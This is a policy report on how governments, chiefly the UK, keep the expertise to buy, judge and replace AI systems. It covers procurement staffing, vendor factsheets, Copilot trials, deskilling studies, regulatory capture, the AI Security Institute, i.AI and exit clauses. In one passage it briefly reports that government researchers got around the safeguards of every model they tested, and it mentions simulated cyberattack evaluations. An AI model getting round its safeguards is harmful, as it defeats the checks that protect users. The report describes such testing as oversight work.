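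They also suggest keeping an open-weight model in reserve. Anyone can download such a model and run it on their own machines, so a foreign government cannot switch it off afterwards. They warn that Chinese companies now lead in these models, which could make using them politically awkward. The models also remain weaker at some difficult tasks. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a simulated attack against a company's network. It completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. An office that needs summaries of letters would notice the gap much less than a cyber defence team would.

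A backup model is useful only if someone has already connected it. The teams behind GOV.UK Chat and Extract could test a replacement themselves and would know within days how much worse their service had become. A department that bought a finished assistant would have to wait for its vendor, which might be waiting for a licence from the Commerce Department.

Woodward and Rogoyski concede that the danger to national security is mostly in the future, because most successful cyberattacks still exploit basic failings such as unpatched software. For many public services, three weeks without the newest model would be a nuisance, but staff could do the work by hand. A council that lost Extract could go back to digitising its own planning records, as long as it still employed officers who could read the old maps.

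## Can officials judge the AI systems they buy and regulate?

An officer can check how Extract traced an old map because she could have traced it herself. Officials judging a whole AI product seldom have that advantage. They rely on the vendor's account, evaluations that vary in quality, and their own knowledge of the job, which may fade as AI does more of the work.

### Who does the checking

About 6,000 British civil servants handle purchasing in the Government Commercial Function. In June 2025 MPs on the Public Accounts Committee reported that only 15 of them managed technology suppliers full time, a number they called "simply not tenable", according to Civil Service World. Government spends around £14 billion a year with these suppliers, or more than £900 million for each of the 15. That ratio somewhat overstates the problem, because other officials manage technology contracts alongside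 different work. Computer Weekly's *Whitehall fails to recognise digital procurement challenge, says PAC* reports that the £14 billion is a third-party estimate, since government has no central record of the spending.

Andrew Forzani, the government's chief commercial officer, told the committee that he wanted to raise the basic level of digital experience among all 6,000. That would help a buyer in a small agency notice a missing exit clause, but it would help less in negotiations with Microsoft or Google, whose negotiators do this full time. DSIT was setting up a centre of digital purchasing specialists, but planned only 24 for the whole of government. The MPs feared that the centre would end up giving advice while generalists kept running the purchases.

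Officials also need to know which systems to check. A minister said in November 2026 that government does not centrally track departments' use of AI models. Some departments may keep good lists, and the Cabinet Office was able to say which companies' models its tools ran on in response to a freedom of information request. But if a serious fault turned up in one model, ministers would have to ask each department whether it used that model, as HHS had to ask its divisions where they used Claude.

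Departments rely on suppliers for much of their evidence about the AI systems they buy. In October 2026 the MP Ben Spencer asked whether the Department for Work and Pensions had discussed its AI purchases with GDS and two cyber security bodies. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), did not mention any discussions. It said suppliers must provide "relevant AI and security evidence", which the department assesses against its security requirements throughout the contract. This check might reveal that a tool could leak claimants' records, but not that it misreads doctors' letters. The department may test accuracy separately, but the reply did not mention such tests.

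### What vendors disclose

The evidence vendors provide can be thin. The GovAI Coalition, which American state and local governments founded in 2023, asks AI vendors to complete a factsheet of 23 open questions about how they built and tested a product. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, analysed 39 completed factsheets and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies. Two researchers scored the answers from 1 to 3 for how much they disclosed, using a scale published by the Center for Democracy & Technology, and settled disagreements by discussion.

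Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 got full marks. On training data, 22 got the lowest mark. One wrote only that its model learned from "tens of thousands of images". Performance results were missing for 21 vendors, though 18 of those mentioned a measure, such as accuracy, without a number. Another vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". i.AI's 90% for Extract also needed explaining, but i.AI had published how it scored the maps, so an outsider could work out what the figure left out. None of the vendors reported a test on public data, so a buyer could not compare two products on the same questions.

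Several vendors told the researchers that they saw the factsheet as a way to attract customers. The coalition publishes completed factsheets in a searchable registry, which encourages this view. Vendors also worry about lawsuits and about competitors reading their answers. Some buyers weren't asking for more information. A finance specialist in a small city said they cared only about how the product solved the problem, not about the programming. That is a sensible basis for a shortlist, but a poor one for approving a system that will affect residents. The coalition's own reviewers mainly check that vendors have answered every question.

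The sample is small, and these vendors chose to deal with a coalition devoted to governing AI, so others may disclose even less. Vendors may also be franker in private. Kuehnert and colleagues think the factsheets are most useful for starting a conversation. One vendor wrote that it manages bias through "a mandatory human review process". An official could ask who the reviewers are, how long they spend on each case and how often they overrule the software. But she would have to know to ask these questions, so a buyer with some expertise gets much more from a factsheet than one with none.

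A buyer who finds a fault may also be unable to fix it. Many colleges use software that predicts which students will drop out, so that advisers can help them. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) used 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario to test six ways of making such predictions fairer between groups of students. They corrected the predictions without changing the model, because a college that buys one usually can't change it. The corrections mostly moved mistakes from one group to another. Two of them favoured groups that were already doing well, because the researchers had used a group's size to decide whether it was disadvantaged. An administrator could have seen fairness scores improve while struggling students in small groups still got no call from an adviser.

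This was a simulation at one college. Even full access to the model would not have made its predictions fair by every common definition, since no method can do that when groups graduate at different rates. But a college with full access could at least change what the model predicts or which data it uses.

### Canada's list of government AI

Unlike Britain, Canada has a central register of its federal government's AI systems, published in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries. Government staff had built 43% of the systems and outside vendors 38%, with Microsoft alone supplying 46 systems. The entries come from only 42 of the more than 200 federal organisations, and the researchers could not tell how many of the others use AI.

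About a quarter of the entries do not specify what data the system uses, and few describe how staff learn to use it or recognise its errors. Some entries are also more open about uncertainty than others. The entry for a legal research tool describes it as a pilot and mentions a comparison with ordinary research. The entry for a system that verifies identity documents claims reliable results "when certain criteria are met", so an official in another department cannot learn from the entry when to distrust the system.

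Das and colleagues studied descriptions, not the systems themselves, so a department that wrote nothing about training may still have trained its staff well. The register is already useful for buying. The researchers found departments adopting a chatbot built by the broadcasting regulator, and a new buyer can see who else has the same supplier and phone them. The register would be more useful for judging systems if each entry named the person who tested the system and gave the error rate they found.

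### Two evaluations of Copilot

Two British evaluations of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant inside Word, Outlook, Teams and other office software, show how much the design of a test affects what officials learn from it. The Government Digital Service ran a trial with 20,000 staff in 12 organisations from September to December 2024. Its *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reported that users saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or 13 working days a year.

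Near the end of the trial, GDS asked users to choose a time band for their average daily saving, from less than five minutes to more than an hour. It took the middle of each band, counted the top one as 60 minutes, and averaged the results. The 7,115 people who answered were probably keener on Copilot than the rest. Only 2% of them had never used it, whereas about a fifth of licence holders were inactive in a typical month. If the people who didn't answer had saved no time, the average across all 20,000 would have been about nine minutes. The true average is probably between nine and 26 minutes, if users can estimate their savings at all. The report does not describe a comparison group without Copilot.

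GDS warned that these were users' own estimates and that it could not tell how they had spent the time they saved. A ministerial statement in UK Parliament (2025) nevertheless praised the trial's "robust methodology". Microsoft publicised the figure as nearly two weeks a year for each person, and its advertisement for an online session, *Unlocking Government Productivity with AI*, calls the trial an "Independent Evaluation". GDS is independent of Microsoft, but it took its usage figures from Microsoft's dashboard and its time savings from users, most of whom wanted to keep the product.

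The Department for Business and Trade had 1,000 licences in the same trial, and its own analysts ran a separate evaluation (Thomas and Woolgar, *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report*, 2025). They gave about 70% of the licences to volunteers and 30% to randomly chosen staff. They then asked everyone to keep a diary for a week (Department for Business and Trade, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot*, 2025). Users noted how long each task took, how long it would have taken without Copilot, whether they used the result, and whether they would have done the task at all without the tool.

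The analysts counted time as lost if someone had discarded the result or had only done the task because Copilot was there. For example, a manager who spends half an hour generating an unnecessary picture for a slide has lost that half hour, even if she truthfully reports that drawing it herself would have taken two hours. This correction turned an average saving of 1.5 hours per image into a loss of half an hour, and reduced the saving on data analysis from 2 hours to 0.6. The saving on drafting documents, which people have to do anyway, barely changed.

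The department did not publish a daily total, but multiplying its average savings by the number of uses in the 300 diaries gives almost an hour per person per working day before the corrections and about 25 minutes after them. The corrected figure is almost the same as the GDS figure. This agreement gives limited reassurance, because both figures depend on users' estimates and only about a third of users replied in each case.

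The analysts also watched six Copilot users and five colleagues without it do the same short tasks. Someone who did not know which group had produced each piece of work marked it out of five.

| Task | Average time with Copilot | Without | Accuracy with Copilot | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s | 4.3 | 4 |
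| Making slides | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s | 1.5 | 5 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Copilot clearly helped with summaries. Its users were slower and less accurate in Excel, although the diaries had recorded time saved on data analysis. They finished their slides sooner but made many more mistakes, and the faster work would have counted as a success in a survey about time saved. Eleven people are far too few to settle any of this, and the department treats the results only as a supplement to its other findings. It also interviewed six staff without licences, who had noticed no improvement in their colleagues' productivity. It concluded that it had no robust evidence of higher productivity, though measuring productivity was not the evaluation's main aim.

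Officials could see the difference between these evaluations without understanding language models, by asking who had replied, what the users were being compared with, and whether anyone had checked the work. Government already employs statisticians and social researchers who routinely ask such questions, so it has more skill in judging AI than the number of its AI specialists suggests. But a department benefits from this skill only if it involves these staff before handing out the licences, because once everyone has the tool, it is too late to pick a random group or time the old way of working.

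In the diaries, 22% of the department's respondents said Copilot had presented false information as fact at least once, and 43% said it never had. The analysts could not tell whether the 43% had received no false information or had failed to notice it.

### Whether relying on AI weakens the skill of checking it

Some of the clearest evidence comes from programmers, because a researcher can test exactly what they understand. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant that would write the whole program if asked. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. The group with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The assistant did not make people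 significantly faster, since some spent much of their time writing questions to it.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Those who let it write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result averaged 86%, while those who kept asking it to fix their errors averaged 24%. These groups were tiny and people chose their own approach, so the better learners may just have been more curious. Shen and Tamkin tested people straight after the task, so the study doesn't show how much either group would remember a month later.

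Fan (2026) reviewed other experiments in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* and found that AI reliably improves people's work while they are using it, but its effect on what they can do alone varies from clearly harmful to clearly helpful. In a trial with about 1,000 school students, those with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than those with no AI, but 17% worse in a later exam without it. Students whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers did no worse in the exam than those who had no AI. In another experiment, people who had used an assistant scored higher on a supervised test without it, and the gain was mainly among those who had asked it to explain ideas. Fan concludes that nobody can yet say whether AI is eroding skills across a whole population.

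Those experiments mostly involved people who were still learning. A Polish study looked at whether experts lose skills they already have. It compared bowel examinations that 19 experienced doctors did without AI in the three months before and the three months after their clinics introduced software that points out growths on the screen. The share of examinations in which the doctors found growths that may become cancer fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning. If the software caused the fall, the doctors may have got used to waiting for it to point out growths, since they would not have forgotten their training in three months. But the study was not randomised, and the patients may have changed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025)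 against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

A later Norwegian trial did not find the same loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used similar software. Less experienced doctors found larger growths in 31.9% of examinations before they had the software and 39.5% with it. Afterwards, without the software, their rate was not significantly different from their original rate. Experienced doctors' results hardly changed. But only six of the 13 were experienced, and the margin of error allows for a fall of up to about five percentage points among them, close to the Polish result. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so the differing results don't come from rival research groups.

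These results apply best to officials who are new to a job. A trainee who asks an assistant to decide whether a claimant qualifies, and copies the answer, is much like the programmers who scored badly. She would learn more if she decided first and then asked the assistant what she had missed. The evidence is too mixed to predict that an experienced caseworker would lose skill. Spotting a growth on a screen also depends on quick perception, which may fade differently from knowledge of a regulation's exceptions.

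Nobody appears to have run a comparable experiment on civil servants. A department could run one cheaply by giving caseworkers a few old files each quarter to decide without AI, then comparing their decisions with the correct ones. If scores fell in the teams that used AI most, managers would know before those teams had to catch a serious mistake.

### The argument from regulatory capture

Another concern is that officials will know a great deal about AI, but only what companies have told them. Economists call it regulatory capture when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. In 1971 George Stigler argued that industries often want regulation and shape it to their own advantage, for instance by using licences to keep out competitors. Capture can happen without bribery or bad faith. If officials get their facts, vocabulary and training from a few companies, they will tend to regard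 the risks those companies worry about as the serious ones. They will also hear quickly from lobbyists about what a rule costs, but may never hear about the harm it prevents.

Aviation shows how relying on a company's experts to judge its products can go wrong. For decades the US Federal Aviation Administration has let employees of aircraft makers do much of the work of certifying their own planes, because they know the designs best. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a control system that the agency had not fully understood pushed their noses down. A House committee concluded in 2020 that the agency had delegated too much and that Boeing had withheld crucial information from it.

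A ministry whose daily work depends on an AI product may hesitate to pass a law that would make the product more expensive or drive it from the market. The Guardian's *UK government rollout of Humphrey AI tool raises fears* (2025) reported that the civil service's Humphrey tools ran on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns against training AI on creative work without permission, had obtained the details and said that government could not regulate these companies effectively while "baking them into its inner workings". At the time, ministers were deciding how copyright law should treat those companies.

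DSIT replied that a government could use AI and still make rules for it, and compared this to the NHS both buying and regulating medicines. The comparison works against the department, because the NHS buys medicines but a separate body, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, decides whether anyone may sell them. That agency also relies on companies' data, but it has scientists who can analyse the data. For AI, DSIT signs the partnerships, runs GDS, which builds on the models, and houses the AI Security Institute. No British body licenses advanced AI models. DSIT's stronger defence is that Humphrey's developers pay for models as they use them and can replace one company's with another's.

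Recent events only partly support the customer version of the argument. Labour promised a law on the most powerful AI models in July 2024, and ministers were already putting it off by early 2025, months before they signed with Google and OpenAI. They may have delayed the law and formed the partnerships for the same reasons, to attract AI companies and stay on good terms with Washington. In the United States, dependence did not stop the Trump administration from banning Claude or restricting the export of Anthropic's newest models. Dependence had an effect later, when HHS decided that it could not do without Claude. Politicians may be willing to act against a supplier that their officials would rather keep.

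### The AI Security Institute as an overseer

The AI Security Institute is the best British test of the capture argument because it has the technical staff that most overseers lack. By 2025 it had more than 100 of them, several of whom had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They write their own tests, so companies don't choose the questions, and in 2024 the Institute released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. The Institute also reports the weaknesses it finds, and in 2025 it said its researchers had found ways around the safeguards of every system they had tested.

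Staff who used to work for AI companies might share their former colleagues' assumptions, but they also know where a company is likely to have cut corners. The Federal Aviation Administration struggled partly because too few of its own engineers understood the planes, which is much less of a problem for the Institute.

The Institute's weak point is its access to models. Companies can decide which unreleased models to lend it and for how long, and this affects what it can publish. When it released results on five leading models in May 2024, it did not name them, so departments could not use the scores to choose a supplier. It later named some of the models it tested, including a version of Claude and OpenAI's o1. It can test open-weight models such as Kimi K3 without permission, but this helps British departments less, because their tools mostly run on American models that only their makers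 can supply.

Technical skill also does little to protect the Institute's work from ministers' decisions. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, not the Institute's researchers, decided to rename the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. The same day, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore AI in public services. Critics took this as a sign that ministers were moving closer to the industry. Ministers said they were concentrating on the gravest risks, such as cyberattacks and weapons. The Institute's expertise is also hardest to replace on those risks.

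The Institute cannot block the release of a model or fine anyone, so companies have less reason to capture it than they would a licensing body, although they might care more if Parliament gave it those powers. It also wasn't created to help the ordinary buyers who purchase most AI. Its researchers are Britain's strongest team for judging AI, and they can measure how far a model gets through a simulated cyberattack. But a council that wants to know whether a chatbot explains housing benefit correctly has to find out for itself.

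### Purchasing as a way of making policy

Some critics think the greater danger is that buying AI will take decisions away from officials altogether. In *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government 'for the People'?*, Goodwin and Salem (2026) describe AI as a second wave of privatisation. They say the first wave replaced public workers with contractors, and AI now replaces both with systems built by private companies. They work for the Center for Progressive Reform, an American think tank that favours a strong civil service.

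Goodwin and Salem argue that when an AI system carries out a whole process, including parts that used to require someone's judgement, the agency's settings are in effect a policy because they determine what happens to people. An American agency that wants to change a rule usually has to publish a draft, invite comments and respond to them, and career officials do most of that work. An agency that buys software has few such duties, and political appointees can dominate the decision. Goodwin and Salem add that career officials can warn Congress about abuses, as one did when the first Trump administration held back military aid to Ukraine, but a system that has replaced those officials will not.

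One Canadian system in the register picks out "essential details" for officers who decide whether an employer needs to hire a foreign worker. Somebody had to decide which details were essential. If a minister had written that list into a regulation, employers and unions could have objected to it. When the list is a software setting, they may never learn of it, and the officers may not know who chose it.

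Goodwin and Salem's main example fits their argument less well. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was between political leaders and a company over uses that the company refused to allow. It shows that ministers and executives can settle grave questions through a contract, but not that AI had taken over work from career officials. The federal civil service has shrunk, but mainly because the administration cut it. Goodwin and Salem's claim that people consistently trust AI's recommendations over human judgement is also too strong. In some experiments, people abandoned an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it was still more accurate than they were.

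Purchasing can be open to outside views. The General Services Administration, for example, changed its AI contract clause in response to outside comments. It did this before any formal rulemaking, so the openness was voluntary, and another agency could skip it. But career contracting officers write and enforce such clauses. If they had the skill and the authority, purchasing might give the civil service more influence over AI.

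In the long run, Goodwin and Salem want government to design its own AI tools and stop depending on companies' models. Many agencies could build the tools, but few governments could pay to develop the models. In the short run, they want Congress to act on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, either by barring contractors from supplying AI with those capabilities or by making the Defense Department certify that it does not use AI for them. A general model that can sort a company's emails can also sort a population's, so a ban on the capability would cover nearly every product on the market. Certification is more practical, but to certify honestly, the department would need someone with access to the systems' logs and enough expertise to recognise surveillance in them.

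## Which arrangements leave expertise inside government?

The most direct way for a government to keep AI expertise is to employ people who have it. Britain has tried this on a small scale since November 2023 with the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI), the team that built Extract. A public body that cannot hire such a team has to get the knowledge from its suppliers by contract, or keep several suppliers available so that it depends less on any one of them.

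### The Incubator for AI

i.AI employs engineers who build systems and evaluators who test them, so it holds two of the four kinds of expertise itself. It has grown slowly. The team started with 30 people, and ministers promised 70 in early 2024. It had 43 that September, according to PublicTechnology's *Incubator for AI grows to 40-plus staff* (2024), and 46 the following June. By July 2026 there were about 60, most of them from outside the civil service, according to the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence's website.

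i.AI spent only £5 million of its £12 million budget in 2024–25, according to Fudzilla's *UK’s AI ‘hit squad’ can’t hire enough staff* (2025), which draws on the Financial Times. DSIT blamed the underspend mainly on delays in recruitment, though it denied having trouble hiring. Nearly 250 people had applied for some recent posts, so the delays may have come from selecting and vetting candidates as much as from attracting them.

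The whole team cost less that year than the £8.2 million planning contract with Google Cloud, although the contract lasts about two years. Extract is the best evidence that the money was well spent, because i.AI published how often the tool fails. There is less evidence for its other tools. In a pilot of its consultation tool, Consult, officials left the results unchanged in 60% of cases. That would be a poor score for an unsupervised tool, but the corrections show that officials were still reading the replies.

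Critics of in-house teams say they are slow and duplicate products already on the market. Redbox, i.AI's assistant for summarising official documents, supports the complaint about duplication. By April 2025, about 2,000 of the more than 3,100 civil servants with access were using it each month. That is roughly two thirds, compared with four fifths of licence holders in the government's Copilot trial. The two groups of users were different, so the gap may mean little, but officials did not obviously prefer the government's own assistant. Extract is easier to defend because few companies would build a product for reading old English planning maps. It took about a year to go from trial to national release.

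Skilled staff also leave. i.AI's website lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI among the places where former members now work, alongside the NHS and the Ministry of Justice. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) shows that Laura Gilbert, the team's former head, was working for the Ellison Institute when she appeared before MPs in March 2025. The institute's founder, Larry Ellison, also co-founded Oracle, which sells cloud services to government. A departure does less damage when another public body can run the team's tools, as the housing ministry has prepared to do with Extract.

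Shahrukh Wani, who co-wrote a draft playbook on how i.AI grew, recommends paying technical staff well, giving them freedom and hard problems, and creating senior posts for people who don't want to become managers. In *How to build an AI team in government*, Wani (2026) calls the team a success, citing faster planning decisions. But Google Cloud is building the planning tool under contract, and the four-week target has not yet been met.

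Reorganisation is another risk. i.AI began in the Cabinet Office and moved to DSIT with the Government Digital Service (GDS) after the 2024 election. In July 2026, after Andy Burnham became prime minister, the government announced that it would abolish DSIT and split its work between the Cabinet Office and two other departments, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Machinery of government changes* (2026). Local Government Lawyer's *Vendor lock-in on public sector data is an "unacceptable point of weakness"* reports that the same committee had complained a month earlier that the previous move had "hamstrung" delivery.

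i.AI's next large project will put its engineers inside local government. Under a 12-month memorandum signed on 20 November 2026, they will work day to day in the Liverpool City Region Combined Authority and its six councils from January 2027, according to the Cabinet Office. They will first build tools to help advisers find 16- to 24-year-olds who are out of work and education, or may soon be. The public will own the tools, and trained advisers will make the decisions about each person.

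The arrangement resembles the GOV.UK assistant for jobseekers, except that i.AI's engineers have no product to sell. Council staff could learn a great deal about building and testing in a year, but only if the region assigns its own developers to work beside i.AI's. The Cabinet Office did not announce who would maintain the tools in 2028. It also hopes to work with England's other mayoral authorities, but i.AI is too small to do that in the same way, because sending five engineers to each of a dozen regions would leave nobody for other work.

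### Singapore's in-house team

Singapore's Open Government Products is an older team of the same kind, inside the Government Technology Agency. It builds ordinary software as well as AI. One of its products, FormSG, lets officials put forms online themselves instead of paying a contractor for each one. Another, Pair, is an AI assistant that sends officials' questions to commercial models through software the team wrote and controls, so the team can replace the model without retraining officials. The team's members spend each January building prototypes instead of doing their normal work, and some of the prototypes become products.

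Most accounts of the team's results come from the team itself, so they are weaker evidence than i.AI's tests of Extract. Singapore also has advantages that Britain lacks. It has no separate city or county governments, so one central team can reach nearly every public body. Its government considers private salaries when it sets public pay.

### Pay and the one-in-ten target

Britain has roughly half a million civil servants, and digital staff made up 5.7% of them at the last published count. Government would need about 21,500 more to reach its 2030 target of 10%. The schemes that train new people are much smaller. TechTrack, an apprenticeship programme, aims for 2,000 trainees by 2030, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026), a summary of a letter from DSIT to MPs.

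The AI Accelerator trains existing officials, such as data analysts, to become data scientists and machine learning engineers. It produced 49 graduates in its first year, according to *One year of AI Accelerator* (2026), a government blog post. In the second cohort, 25 people from 17 organisations built projects including chatbots and tools that search documents before answering. They learn to build systems, a skill government otherwise buys from consultancies, and they already know how their departments work. Departments can now pay for their own cohorts, and Northern Ireland's statistics agency did so first. But a data analyst who becomes a data scientist already counts towards the 10% target, so the programme can make government more skilled without bringing it closer to that target.

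Pay makes it harder to keep expertise inside government. In 2024–25, i.AI paid its staff £67,300 on average, according to Fudzilla, while the median civil servant earned £35,680. Software engineers at OpenAI start on about $238,000, according to a salary-tracking website. Those are probably American salaries, so the gap may be smaller in London, but no plausible pay reform would close it.

Government can compete for people who care about more than salary. Gilbert told MPs that it has to offer pay "where they do not feel stupid for taking the job", and that younger people with a dream will accept less. She also favoured "tours of duty", in which specialists join for a fixed period. These would bring in recent industry knowledge, but a department that relied on them would lose it every two or three years, much like the agencies that take US Tech Force fellows.

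The government already has a higher pay scale for digital specialists, and 36 organisations have adopted it. DSIT's modelling suggests that departments could save £105.5 million a year by using this scale to replace temporary workers with permanent staff. But DSIT told MPs that headcount limits can stop a department from hiring even when it has the need and the money, and that GDS does not control hiring or pay in other departments. IET's *UK plans for AI-powered civil service risk collapse under outdated tech* reports that 70% of government bodies found it hard to recruit and keep staff with AI skills.

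Mian promised a digital workforce strategy in the last quarter of 2026 and proposals for further pay reform by the end of March 2027. He also plans to pilot placements for senior software developers returning to work after a long break, who may value secure, flexible work more than the highest salaries on the market. These dates may slip, as earlier ones have. According to the Institute for Government, the government first scheduled its plan for the whole civil service workforce for summer 2025, then for the end of that year, then for the first half of 2026.

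Staff cuts can remove the skill of judging AI faster than any of these schemes can build it. In October 2026, an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture said that cuts had made it "untenable" to keep a human in the loop (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). A department in that position may have nobody to notice when its AI tools are wrong, even if the tools are excellent.

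### Exit plans and who owns what

Contracts can require a supplier to pass on some of its knowledge, and they cost much less than an in-house team. They mainly strengthen government's ability to run systems and buy well. The UK government's template for large service contracts requires the supplier to write an exit plan early on and to help its successor take over. The long-standing Continuity of Services clause in US federal contracts requires a departing contractor to provide training and keep experienced staff available for up to 90 days. Since September 2025, cloud companies in the European Union have had to help customers move to a competitor, and from 12 January 2027 they may not charge for it.

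These terms help only agencies that use them. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to guard against lock-in when buying AI, for instance with terms on transferring knowledge and moving data to another supplier. Eighteen months later the health department, HHS, announced that only Claude would meet its needs.

An exit plan is more useful if the agency has budgeted for it. If the hypothetical department with 10,000 staff recorded its £3.0 million switching cost when it signed the contract, officials would have a reason to reduce it. British departments generally lose money they have not spent by the end of the year, so the Treasury would have to promise the exit funds instead of letting the department save them up.

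The contract also has to specify who owns the work that officials do inside the product. Prompts are text and easy to copy, but the steps of an automated workflow may exist only as settings in the vendor's software, even if the agency owns the idea. The agency should therefore ask to be able to export the steps, the connections to other systems and the log of officials' corrections at any time, in a format that other software can read. It should keep the test set itself and never give the vendor all of it.

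### A handover test for a document-reading tool

Suppose a council buys a tool that reads residents' letters and fills in a form with the name, address, date and type of request. The contract could include a handover test, which the council would run before the supplier's engineers left.

| Part of the test | What the council's staff do without help | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Install | Two people who did not build the tool set it up on an empty account, using only the written instructions | It processes 20 letters within five working days |
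| Repair | They look for three faults that an outsider has planted, such as a changed date format | They fix each one within two working days |
| Judge | They run the tool on 200 letters the supplier has never seen and mark the results by hand | Accuracy is no more than five points below the supplier's figure |
| Replace | They connect another company's model and run the same 200 letters | Accuracy is within five points of the original after 15 working days |
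| Leave | They export all records, prompts and corrections and load them into an ordinary database | A random sample of 100 records matches the originals |

The five-point allowance makes the council unlikely to fail a good tool by chance. If a tool is right 90% of the time, its score on 200 random letters will usually fall within about four points of 90% (1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 200) = 0.042). With 413 documents, as in i.AI's test of Extract, the margin would be about three points. A council that wanted to detect a smaller drop in accuracy would have to mark more letters.

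Marking could cost nearly as much as the engineering. Two digital staff working for six weeks would cost about £14,000, at the government's average of £61,000 a year per permanent employee. If each letter took as long to process by hand as a planning document, between 15 minutes and two hours, 200 of them would take 50 to 400 hours and cost £1,500 to £12,000 at £30 an hour. The total would be under £30,000, which is worth paying on a contract the size of the £8.2 million planning deal but hard to justify for a £20,000 subscription. The supplier would also charge for keeping its engineers available. If the council held back a tenth of the fee until its staff passed, the supplier would have a reason to train them well.

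Anthropic has promised that GDS will be able to maintain the GOV.UK assistant independently, which is the result such a test would check. The American and British standard clauses only require the supplier to help. An agency can comply with all of them, receive a full set of documents and hold a training day, and still discover the following month that nobody can restart the system.

Writing a good test takes some of the expertise the test is meant to protect. In Britain, some of that expertise could come from the Digital Commercial Centre of Excellence, a joint team of purchasing and technology specialists described in Civil Service World's *MPs ‘must wait’ for answers to concerns about departments’ tech procurement*. With only 24 planned posts, the centre probably couldn't write a test for every contract, but it could publish one for councils to adapt.

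### Platforms that offer several models

An agency can also reduce its dependence on one supplier by putting several companies' models behind a single service. The General Services Administration (GSA) opened USAi for this purpose in August 2025. Federal agencies can try the models for free, and managers can see how much their staff use them. When GSA withdrew Claude in February 2026, the other models remained available. i.AI likewise designed Redbox to work with more than one company's models.

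The US Defense Intelligence Agency began a 90-day push in 2026 to build an AI platform for its whole workforce, and it has adopted the Model Context Protocol (Edwards, 2026, *Maj. Gen. Robert Kinney on DIA's AI Sprint, MCP Adoption*). The protocol is an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting AI models to databases and other software. If an engineer uses it to connect a model to an intelligence archive, another company's model should be able to use the same connection. The agency would then have less to rebuild after changing supplier, though it would still have to adjust instructions written for the old model.

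A platform like USAi gives the central team practice in running systems and lets buyers compare products before they pay. It does much less to improve ordinary users' judgement. An official might ask three models whether a student grant counts as income for a certain benefit and get two yeses and one no. She can't rely on the majority answer, because models trained on similar text can share a mistake. She needs to know the rule, or her department needs to test the models on benefit questions with known answers to find out which handles them best.

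Open-weight models go further, because neither the supplier nor its government can switch them off. They are months behind the leading models. Kimi K3's results on the simulated cyberattack show that this gap matters for difficult work, but a slightly older model is often good enough for reading letters or planning documents.

Whether a department would save money by running its own server depends on volume. If it rented a server with eight AI chips for £20 an hour, keeping it on all year would cost £175,200. Extract cost 10p a document in its 2025 trial, so the department would have to process about 1.75 million documents a year before its own server became cheaper. Running the server only in office hours, about 2,000 hours a year, would cost £40,000 and lower the break-even point to 400,000 documents. English councils had put just over 1,000 documents through Extract by mid-June 2026. A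 smaller model on one chip would be cheaper still, but the department would also need engineers to keep it secure and up to date. Several departments could share a server and its staff, which would suit Britain better than having each build its own.

Engineers who run an open-weight model learn more about building and running AI than they would by renting a model. An open-weight model is as hard to test as any other.

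### What MPs recommended and how government replied

In June 2026 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote that the government seemed "worryingly comfortable" with its dependence on a few large suppliers. It asked GDS for a strategy to end lock-in, with targets for using a wider range of suppliers and quarterly progress reports. It also wanted public bodies to prefer open-source software, and it asked for a public dashboard showing the break clauses in cloud contracts, according to Computer Weekly's *SIT Committee urges Palantir exit in push to end US cloud grip*.

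The committee's most contentious proposal was that the government use the break clause in Palantir's NHS data contract in February 2027, publish a fully costed exit plan by the end of 2026, and either build a replacement or buy one from a British company. Onwurah (2026), in *The government's overreliance on firms like Palantir is undermining its vision*, argues that several firms sell similar software. She may be right, but the NHS would also have to replace everything its staff have built with Palantir's. HMRC took most of a decade to regain control of its outsourced systems, while the committee's report left the government eight months. A costed plan would at least show whether February 2027 was realistic.

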